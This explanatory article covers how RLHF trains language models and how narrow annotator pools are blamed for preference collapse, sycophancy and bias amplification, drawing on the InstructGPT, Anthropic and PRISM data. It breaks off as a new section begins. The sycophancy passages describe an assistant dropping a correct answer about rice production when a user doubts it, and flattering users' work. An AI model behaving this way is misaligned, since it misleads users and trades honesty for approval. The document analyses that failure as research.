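# Preference collapse, sycophancy and bias amplification from narrow annotator pools in RLHF

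## How preference training works and what narrow annotator pools are blamed for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to give answers that people prefer. Developers show people, called annotators, pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. The annotators who judged the answers in a dataset are its annotator pool. These pools tend to be small, and their members tend to resemble one another. Critics blame this narrowness for chatbots that lose minority preferences (preference collapse), flatter their users (sycophancy), and show stronger biases than their annotators did (bias amplification).

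### From a judgment to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure that most later work follows. The OpenAI team began with GPT-3, which had learned from internet text to predict the next word and often failed to follow users' instructions. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. The result served as the reference model, meaning the model before it is optimised for people's preferences, which takes three more steps.

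The first step is to collect preference comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator chose the second. Developers rely on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. A small team can also produce many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. With 33,000 prompts, a team of about 40 produced at least about 200,000 comparisons.

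The second step turns the comparisons into a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. Nobody supplies the right number for any answer. Developers instead assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, under which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

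$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r(x,A)* is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. To fit the reward model, developers search for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimising this loss over all *n* comparisons:

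$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

In each comparison, *y^w* is the answer the annotator preferred and *y^l* is the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. When 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A scores 0.85 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 70% chance of A being preferred. A split among annotators therefore produces a narrow gap between scores. The scores don't record which annotators preferred which answer, because the formula has no term for the annotator.

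In the third step, developers optimise the language model against the reward model. They let it answer prompts, score the answers, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. If the score were all that counted, the best a model could do would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, including answers that score well only because the reward model has a weakness. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

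$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The trained model is π and the reference model is π_ref. The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve some variety.

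The weight β sets how strongly training penalises a model for diverging from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often and 51% of annotators prefer A, so that A's reward is 0.04 points higher. A model that always answers A gets 0.02 points more reward on average than one that gives each answer half the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.69. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.69, far more than the gain in reward. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.007, which is less than the gain, so training favours the change. A small β thus means strong optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this weight, so there a large β means strong optimisation.

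Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same penalised objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Best-of-N draws N answers to each prompt from the reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training.

### Three different failures

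Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It describes a trained model that gives almost no probability to an answer that a sizeable share of people prefer. For example, if 51% of people who ask for a drink suggestion prefer coffee to tea, and the model suggests coffee every time, its preferences have collapsed. Xiao and colleagues show why the proportions can matter by imagining a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, a choice that depends on how many customers want each. Matching proportions is not always desirable, though. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not repeat it half the time. Collapse is a fault when the minority has a different taste or value,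 but much less clearly one when the minority has its facts wrong.

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong or unsound. In a typical example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologises and switches to India when the user doubts the answer and asks whether it is sure. Shapira and colleagues point out that users can also reveal a view without stating it, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Sharma and colleagues use the word more broadly for unwanted approval-seeking, which includes giving warmer feedback on a poem that the user claims to have written. Shapira and colleagues limit it to agreement with a false belief, which is easier to count.

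Bias amplification occurs when a preference is stronger in the model than in the judgments it was trained on. Xiao and colleagues give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a model that expresses the preference as 90 to 10.

A model can have any one of these failures without the others, because each definition compares the model with something different. The apple model amplifies without collapsing, since oranges still come up one time in ten. It is not sycophantic either, provided it favours apples whatever the user says. Collapse can occur alone if every annotator prefers coffee but three in ten people in the public they were recruited from prefer tea. A model that always suggests coffee then leaves out the tea drinkers' preference, but it favours coffee no more than its annotators did. A sycophantic model can still express both sides of a dispute, because it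 tells each user that he or she is right. Shapira and colleagues stress that a bias towards agreement follows the stance in the prompt and does not favour one side of a debate. If the model agrees with users no more often than annotators chose agreeable answers, it is sycophantic without amplifying the annotators' bias.

The failures can also occur together. When annotators mildly prefer agreeable answers and the trained model shows a strong preference for them, the model is sycophantic and has also amplified a bias.

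### One explanation for all three

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no RLHF system can at once represent the full range of human values, stay affordable to train, and hold up under attack or changed conditions. They call this the alignment trilemma. In their view, developers give up representation by collecting thousands of samples from small, homogeneous annotator pools, when by the paper's estimate ten million or more samples would be necessary. They offer this as "a unifying explanation" for preference collapse, sycophancy and bias amplification.

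In Sahoo and colleagues' account, the annotator pool is only one part of the mechanism. Developers want annotators who agree, because agreement makes the data less noisy, so they choose people of similar background, mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They give more weight to annotators who agree with the rest, compress all the judgments into one score, and use the KL penalty to hold the trained model close to the reference model. In the paper's example, a laboratory's annotators in San Francisco find a blunt answer helpful, while those in Tokyo find it harmful. The laboratory treats the disagreement as noise and tightens the penalty to suppress it, and so loses the Tokyo annotators' view.

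Most of that mechanism would work the same way with a pool of any size. The proof that Sahoo and colleagues cite for preference collapse, for instance, concerns the use of a single reward model, a limit that would apply with a million annotators as well as with a thousand. Their argument is also theoretical, and they acknowledge that they have not tested where existing systems fall within the trilemma. "Narrow pools" is therefore shorthand for several causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

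### Four candidate causes

Suppose a developer picked annotators at random from the whole public. On a question that divides the public evenly, a pool of ten would split seven to three, or more lopsidedly, about a third of the time by chance. In a pool of a thousand, a split as uneven as 55 to 45 would be rare. This is sampling error, and recruiting more people reduces it. Collecting more judgments from the same people doesn't solve the problem, since 200,000 comparisons from 40 annotators still record the views of only 40 people.

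But developers rarely recruit annotators at random. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through two companies, kept those who scored well on a screening test, and wrote that the resulting model reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. Recruiting more people from the same source does not correct a skewed pool, because ten thousand recruits would reproduce the slant of the first forty with less random error. The remedy is to recruit different people or give more weight to underrepresented groups.

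Even with a large and balanced annotator pool, the reward model gives each answer a single score. Liu and colleagues observe that the standard Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preference. If annotators in San Francisco like blunt answers and those in Tokyo do not, a blunt answer still gets one score. Recruiting more people in Tokyo would change that score but would not produce a separate one for each city. To solve this, developers would need separate scores for groups or individuals, and would also have to decide whose preferences they mean to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average across everyone, one subgroup's preferences, each person's own, and a robust compromise as possible targets. Switching to DPO would not solve the problem, because DPO also relies on a single score for each answer, implicit in the model's own probabilities.

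Optimisation can also turn an accurate score into lopsided behaviour. Xiao and colleagues show that a bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through the simplest case of best-of-N, in which the reference model gives two answers equally often. The lower-scoring answer is chosen only if all N draws produce it, which has a probability of one in 2^N, or less than one in a thousand with ten draws. The size of the gap between the scores makes no difference, so an answer preferred by a 51% majority is chosen as often as one preferred by 99%. The technical remedies are fewer draws, a larger β or a different penalty. Sahoo and colleagues count the KL penalty among the things that narrow a model, but in the example of the 51% majority above, it is the only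 thing that limits narrowing. Which effect is stronger depends in part on how lopsided the reference model already was.

A developer who misidentifies the cause can waste a lot of money. If a model always suggests coffee because β is too small, hiring ten times as many annotators will not fix it. If the cause is that the pool contained no tea drinkers, raising β will only bring the model back toward the reference model's behavior, which was not based on tea drinkers' ratings either.

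Sycophancy fits this scheme least well. If people in general tend to favour answers that agree with the user, then a larger pool, a better mix and separate scores for each group would all still record that tendency, and even gentle optimisation would pass it on. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that confirms a mistake to one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the annotators' preferences and say that optimisation amplifies it. They propose keeping the same pool and lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim.

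## Who the annotators are

Developers rarely publish the hiring details that determine whether an annotator pool is too small or too uniform. Two projects from 2022 are well documented. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at OpenAI, and Anthropic collected data to train a helpful and harmless assistant. These projects help show how a pool becomes narrow, but they provide little evidence about who judges answers for the chatbots of 2026.

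### The InstructGPT team

Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies people to produce training data. These annotators also carried out the main evaluations of the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues kept the group small so that they could stay in close contact with a few people who did the work full time. They answered the annotators' questions in a shared chat room and revised the written instructions as the project went on.

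Nineteen annotators, fewer than half of the group, answered a voluntary and anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities had about one person each. Three quarters were under 35. Nine in ten had a university degree, and more than a third had a master's. With so few answers, one person changes each figure by about five percentage points. In the survey, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training data, misreports as the share of annotators based in Southeast Asia. The questionnaire did not ask where people lived, though Ouyang and colleagues write that most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

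Sahoo and colleagues describe annotators as mostly Western and educated, which fits this pool's education well but its nationalities badly. The pool was narrow in other ways, since most of its members were young graduates who worked in English and did paid online tasks. For OpenAI's earlier project on summarising text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired and trained their own annotators. The 21 who answered a survey were more likely than this pool's annotators to be White and American.

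To join the InstructGPT team, candidates had to do well on four measures:

- They flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers, and the researchers checked how often these flags matched their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again checked the match.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

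The researchers added the last measure because they wanted a team that could together cover many groups, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic criteria. They looked for about 75% agreement on the first two measures and a score of 6 on the third, but the cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective.

The researchers' own preferences shaped the model too, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. The instructions could change which answers the same annotators preferred. They put helpfulness first when they judged training answers, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because they wrote four in five of the prompts used to train the reward model. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees,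 which skewed the group towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that annotators, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences.

### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited annotators mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They invited only people in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried the site's general and international population and found the data considerably worse, but they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study. They also hired annotators on Upwork but do not say which countries those annotators were from.

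The annotators talked with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful of each pair. The data came to about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

At one stage, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues read their conversations, picked the people who wrote the most sophisticated and varied ones, and kept working with them. This grew into a "select" group of around 30 annotators who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Half came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, but the 15 or so from Mechanical Turk usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. Bai and colleagues explain that these annotators took on more work and that Anthropic paid them by the task, which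 encouraged quick conversations, while it paid Upwork annotators by the hour.

Published counts of the whole pool are unreliable. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at approximately 115 people, citing the page on which Bai and colleagues present a demographic survey. But 115 is only the number of answers from the general group. The survey also has 28 answers from the select group, who got the priority work, which makes 143 people if nobody answered twice. Bai and colleagues give no total for everyone who contributed.

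Of the 28 select annotators, 19 were White, three were Asian and one was Black, while 82% of the general group were White. Thirteen of the select annotators were under 35 and none was older than 54. In the general group, only a quarter were under 35 and 18 people were 55 or older. About two thirds of the general group and seven in ten of the select group had a degree. Anthropic's pool had a wider range of ages and education levels than OpenAI's, but its annotators came from a much narrower range of countries.

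### How a pool narrows

Recruitment narrows the pool of annotators before any of them are tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired through online marketplaces, and Anthropic limited its Mechanical Turk recruitment to workers in one country with one qualification. Language narrows the pool further, because more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so people who could not judge English answers could contribute little.

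Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers can exclude people for their views, even if nobody asks about their background. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers. On 70 of them the better answer is fairly clear, and every candidate matches the researchers 90% of the time. The other 30 depend on taste, such as how blunt an answer should be. Candidates who share the researchers' taste match them on 80% of these pairs, and candidates with a different taste on 30%. The first group scores 87 and the second 72. With a cutoff of 75, the researchers would hire the first group and reject the second, although both are equally careful.

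It is hard to tell how much this happened at OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many candidates failed the test. Their screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same two companies without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. This is evidence against a strong effect of screening, at least among people who had already come through the same companies. In the summarising project, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

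These rates leave room for considerable disagreement. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, and annotators would agree 73% of the time if every pair of answers split them 84 to 16. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or indecision, and some from real differences in preference. The InstructGPT data can't separate these causes because, to limit costs, only one annotator judged most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues note that having several annotators judge the same example could help identify where they disagree and where a single model is unlikely to suit them all.

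Anthropic chose not to filter its annotators by agreement. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They later found that their annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with similar work. (OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement among annotators, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) They also tried having annotators review each other's conversations. Annotators who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two answers was harder in a sophisticated conversation. Dismissing the low scorers would therefore have removed the people most willing to discuss hard subjects.

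Whether such filtering is a fault depends on what the developer wants annotators to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide how a system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category and Anthropic's data in the second.

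Hiring people who agree with the designers is sensible if annotators stand in for the designers, and the pool then doesn't need to represent the public. It doesn't work if annotators are there to show what the public prefers. Coyne thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was consistent about which role annotators had. OpenAI combined its tests of agreement with a question about candidates' sensitivity to different groups. Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but also discussed hard cases with them on a daily chat channel, which made them less independent. Coyne warns more sharply about companies that present annotators as independent judges while keeping much of the control, because responsibility for harmful answers then seems to pass to the annotators.

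A pool's narrowness is also hard to detect by testing only its own annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. This suggests that the models generalize to new annotators from the same team, but it is no evidence about people whom OpenAI would not have hired. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted their annotators' choices well, and they expect it to predict other people's choices if the annotators represent those people well.

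Imai and colleagues tried to measure how uniform preferences are from the comparisons alone. Their method, a variant of DPO, lets the strength of a preference vary between comparisons and learns from the data how much it varies. It generally found less variation in Anthropic's data than in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets with larger and more varied annotator pools. They connect this with Anthropic's smaller pool, but the prompts differ too, since the other two datasets include questions chosen to provoke disagreement. Anthropic's data doesn't identify the annotator behind each comparison, so nobody can use it to check whether some groups of annotators consistently preferred different answers.

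### Disclosure and substitutes in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI stopped publishing details about its annotators after InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about them for GPT-4, released in 2023, or for later work. For its models from GPT-4 to mid-2025, OpenAI has therefore not disclosed how many annotators it used, their countries or education, or how it screened them. Other developers are not much more open. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes limited visibility into who annotates most reward-model datasets, with only partial documentation in technical reports and open datasets. The laboratory papers that Coyne (2026) classified by their treatment of annotators all date from 2019 to 2022. He adds that technical reports often leave the reasons for choices about annotators partial, implicit or unstated.

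Secrecy makes it hard to tell how far other sources of judgment have replaced crowdworkers. There appears to be no public figure for the share of training comparisons that crowdworkers still provide at any large laboratory. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models and AI feedback a major new trend. Four substitutes for crowdworkers are in use, and each reflects particular people's views.

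**User votes** come from people who use the product. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT in training a 2025 update. Votes can come from far more people than a team of contractors includes, but users choose whether to vote, and the company learns little about those who never do. Ouyang and colleagues had already warned that a company's customers and the people who use its product can have different interests, for instance when a customer wants users to stay on a platform as long as possible.

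Recruiting **experts** deliberately narrows the pool. Coyne argues that this is justified when a question has a right answer, because people with the relevant knowledge then provide better evidence. A doctor's view of a drug dose deserves more weight than a layperson's, but a pool of doctors would also pass on to the model their views of how blunt an answer should be, which deserve no extra weight.

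Written rules limit what annotators have to decide. Coyne cites a 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether an answer broke a specific rule, such as one against offering financial advice. Such rules leave less room for an annotator's own idea of harm and give more influence to whoever wrote the rules.

**AI judges** replace human annotators in comparing answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is the best-known example. People write a list of principles, the "constitution". A language model then reads two answers to a prompt and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and training uses that choice much as it would use a human annotator's. Anthropic used this method only for harmlessness. The starting models had already learned helpfulness from human annotators' comparisons, so those annotators still shaped the finished assistant.

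AI judges appeal to developers because they are much cheaper than people and, in early studies that Coyne cites, gave results similar to or better than human feedback. Their views come mainly from the people who wrote their principles and from the text they were trained on. Coyne argues that a constitution is specific enough to contain some of its designers' preferences, whereas an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" contains hardly any. The training text matters because a judge draws on it to decide what a principle means in a particular case. The result may reflect community standards, moral reasoning or a mixture, and it's hard to know which.

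An AI judge can produce a million comparisons, but they all come from one model, so a larger number of them doesn't mean that more people's views are represented. Since no people are hired to make the comparisons, developers who want a broader range of views would have to involve more people in writing the principles or change the judge. Coyne describes one such attempt, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body selects the principles. A related method, Inverse Constitutional AI, extracts principles from human annotators' judgments, so it reintroduces any slant those annotators had.

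Some recorded preferences involve no judge. Mire and colleagues describe some pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, that contain one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. The strong model's answer counts as preferred by design.

The table below compares the documented pools with the undocumented ones. "Identities" means that each judgment is labeled with a code for its annotator, which would let researchers see who disagreed with whom.

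| Dataset | People | Judgments | Countries | Annotator identities released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | At least about 200,000 comparisons | Ten nationalities among the 19 who answered the survey | No |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless (2022) | No total given; 143 survey answers, and roughly 20 people made about 80% of the data at one stage | About 162,000 comparisons | United States for Mechanical Turk; not stated for Upwork | No |
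| GPT-4 and later OpenAI models, to mid-2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| PRISM (2024) | About 1,500 | About 8,000 conversations | 75 | Yes, with demographic details |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,196 | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Five | Yes, with demographic details |

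## What a small sample of annotators gets wrong

If OpenAI had drawn its 40 or so InstructGPT annotators at random from the whole public, chance alone would still have left some groups out. A random pool of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the public, and about a 1.5% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10%. A developer would need 149 annotators for a 95% chance of including at least one person from the 2% group.

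One person reveals little about a group whose members disagree. A random pool of 40 annotators contains, on average, four people from a group that makes up 10% of the population. If that group is evenly split on some question, those four will all take the same side one time in eight, and the group will look unanimous.

Small random pools detect large majorities more reliably than slim majorities. When 60% of the public prefers answer A to answer B, most of a random sample of 40 people will prefer B only about 7% of the time because of sampling error. With a 51% majority, that happens about 39% of the time, which isn't much better than tossing a coin.

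### Why a bigger pool keeps the wrong mix

Suppose half the public is under 35, and 70% of them prefer a brief answer to a long one, but only 40% of older people do. Across the whole public, 55% prefer the brief answer. In a pool where three quarters are under 35, as in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators, 62.5% would prefer it on average, whether the pool had 40 members or 10,000. A random pool of only 44 people would typically be off by the same 7.5 points, in either direction, so on this question 10,000 annotators from the skewed source are about as accurate as 44 random ones.

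A developer who knows the annotators' ages can correct for them by giving each older annotator three times the weight of a younger one. This brings the estimate back to 55%, but 40 weighted annotators give only about as much precision as 30 unweighted ones. Weighting corrects only for traits that the developer has recorded, and people who sign up for online piecework may differ from others their age in ways the developer hasn't recorded. It also can't help a group with nobody in the pool. Outside researchers can't apply it to the InstructGPT or Anthropic data, which lack annotator identities.

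### Forty thousand judgments from forty people

If 40 people make 1,000 comparisons each, the developer has 40,000 judgments but not 40,000 independent opinions, since somebody who likes blunt answers will keep choosing them. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgments by a "design effect":

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of judgments and *K* is the number each annotator makes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between annotators. The result, *n_eff*, is the number of judgments, each from a different person, that would give an equally precise average.

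If ρ is 0, annotators are interchangeable and all 40,000 judgments count as independent. If ρ is 1, each annotator always repeats one verdict, and the judgments are equivalent to only 40 independent ones. ρ is about 0.1 if half the annotators choose the blunter answer about 66% of the time and the other half about 34%. Even that gives a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 40,000 judgments are equivalent to about 400 independent ones.

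| Annotators | Judgments each | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 3,640 | 396 |
| 400 | 100 | 20,100 | 3,670 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 36,700 | 21,050 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Collecting more judgments from the same annotators soon adds little. When ρ is 0.1, 40 annotators give no more information than 400 independent judgments, however many each annotator makes.

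The right value of ρ depends on the question. Careful people will mostly agree on which of two answers gets a date right, so ρ is close to 0 and a pool of 40 may be plenty. How blunt or cautious an answer should be is more a matter of taste, so ρ is probably higher.

Ignoring this dependence makes evidence look stronger than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in tests that compare AI models. They simulated one model whose answers matched those of human annotators and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then counted how many human judgments a statistical test needed to tell them apart.

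In one of their datasets, people judged the toxicity of social media comments, and the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers sampled judgments for each comment separately, as if nobody had judged more than one, 500 judgments were usually enough for the tests. When they kept the batches together, the tests needed 1,000 to 2,500, depending on how they measured the models' performance. They tried only nine budgets, so the increase of two to five times is approximate. It applies to tests of finished models, and the effect of dependent judgments on training a reward model might be larger or smaller.

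### When a sample chooses for everyone

The harm from a poor sample depends on how people use its judgments. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a sample of people chooses a chatbot for everyone else.

"The PRISM Alignment Dataset" contains chatbot ratings from 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The conversation continued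 with the highest-rated model. Participants rated answers from 21 models, 12 commercial and nine openly available, in 8,011 conversations.

Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in Britain and the United States to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, with a quota of at least 300 people each. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that no region would dominate. The full dataset still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and it excludes people who couldn't take part in English.

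Model rankings varied with who did the rating. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much by chance between draws that there was no clear favourite among the top ten models. Rankings also varied by region. For example, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose seven places in Africa. Some of these regional shifts may be sampling error, given how much the ranking moved between random groups of 100.

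Kirk and colleagues ran a welfare experiment to test how much such variation can reduce welfare. A small group picked the model with the highest average rating, and the researchers imagined that everyone else had to use it. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, and others were draws of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. For each draw, they measured how well the chosen model suited the whole population, non-male people, non-white people and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times and compared the resulting distributions.

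Smaller random groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. For any level of average satisfaction, larger groups were at least as likely to choose a model that reached it. In the United States, a group of men also chose a worse model for the whole population than a representative group did. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose badly for people outside it.

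In one result that seems to go the other way, a sample of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100, but non-white people were worse off.

Suppose white people make up 70% of the population and on average rate model A at 70 and model B at 64, while everybody else rates A at 60 and B at 66. A's average is 2.4 points higher than B's overall, but 6 points higher among white people. If a sample of 100 typically misjudges such a gap by about 3 points, a representative sample will pick A about 79% of the time and a white sample about 98%. The white sample picks A more often because it leaves out the group that prefers B on average, and that group is then more likely to get the model it likes less. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that the narrower pool was better.

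Kirk and colleagues also measured how often people rated the selected model highest in the opening turn of a conversation. In the United States, even the best model on this measure reached only 45%, against about 25% for a model picked at random from four. More than half of the participants would therefore prefer one of the other three models, and enlarging the pool would not change that.

The experiment favors large samples because Kirk and colleagues drew the groups from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction they then measured, so a group of 100 was a sizeable part of the population it was choosing for. The groups also chose between finished models, while annotators in RLHF shape a model through thousands of comparisons. The experiment is therefore evidence about whose preferences prevail when a sample chooses for others, but only indirect evidence about how those preferences affect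 a model during training.

### Does representation take ten million samples?

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that representation takes ten million samples or more, and they think developers collect 1,000 to 10,000. It is unclear what they count as a sample, because they use *m* for the number of comparisons in one place and the number of annotators in another. The range they give for developers is too low for comparisons, since the documented projects each gathered well over 100,000, and too high for annotators, since InstructGPT used only about 40.

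The figure of 10 million to 100 million appears in their abstract without a derivation. Their definition of representativeness makes it possible to check:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}[V_h(\pi)]-\hat{V}(\pi)\,\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here *V_h(π)* is the value that person *h* places on the model π, and the first term is the average of that value over the whole population. The second term is the reward model's estimate of this average. A model is representative if the estimate is within ε of the true average.

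This is the same problem that a pollster faces. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the developer samples people at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of people needed for 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01, the strictest that Sahoo and colleagues discuss, this comes to about 18,400 people. The formula does not depend on population size, so the same number would be enough for one city or the whole world, provided the sample was random. Ten million people would reduce the error to about 0.0004.

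More ambitious goals require more people. To estimate a million averages at once, each within 0.01, a developer would need about 87,500 people, each answering every question. Separate estimates for 540 cultural groups would take about 18,400 people per group, or about 10 million in total. Separate group estimates may be closer to what most people mean by global representation, but the definition doesn't require them.

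A model can also meet this definition while ignoring a minority, because the definition measures how accurate the reward estimate is. Suppose 90% of people value a model at 0.9 and the other 10% value it at 0.1, for an average of 0.82. If the reward model also gives 0.82, the error is zero and the model counts as perfectly representative, although it fails one person in ten. Even a model that everyone dislikes would count, as long as the reward model gave it the correct low score. Most complaints about narrow pools are about whom the model serves, which the definition doesn't measure.

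Sahoo and colleagues estimate that current systems, with about 1,000 samples, have an error of about 0.3. A random sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly have an error below 0.05. If their estimate is right, most of the error must come from something other than the number of people, such as who they are or how the developer combines their judgments.

The abstract also announces a proof that representativeness and robustness together require an exponential amount of computation. The version prepared for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop has no proof, only an informal statement of the trilemma and a formula for the minimum number of computing operations. The formula includes an undefined constant and has no derivation. It also divides by *n*, which Sahoo and colleagues use elsewhere for the size of the population. If *n* means the same thing here, the minimum falls as the population grows. They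 acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the computation needed in particular settings. Their broader point, that representing many groups takes more computation than representing one average, doesn't depend on the formula.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

The arithmetic so far assumes that each person has a stable opinion, but survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart can give nearly unrelated answers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in datasets of judgments about AI.

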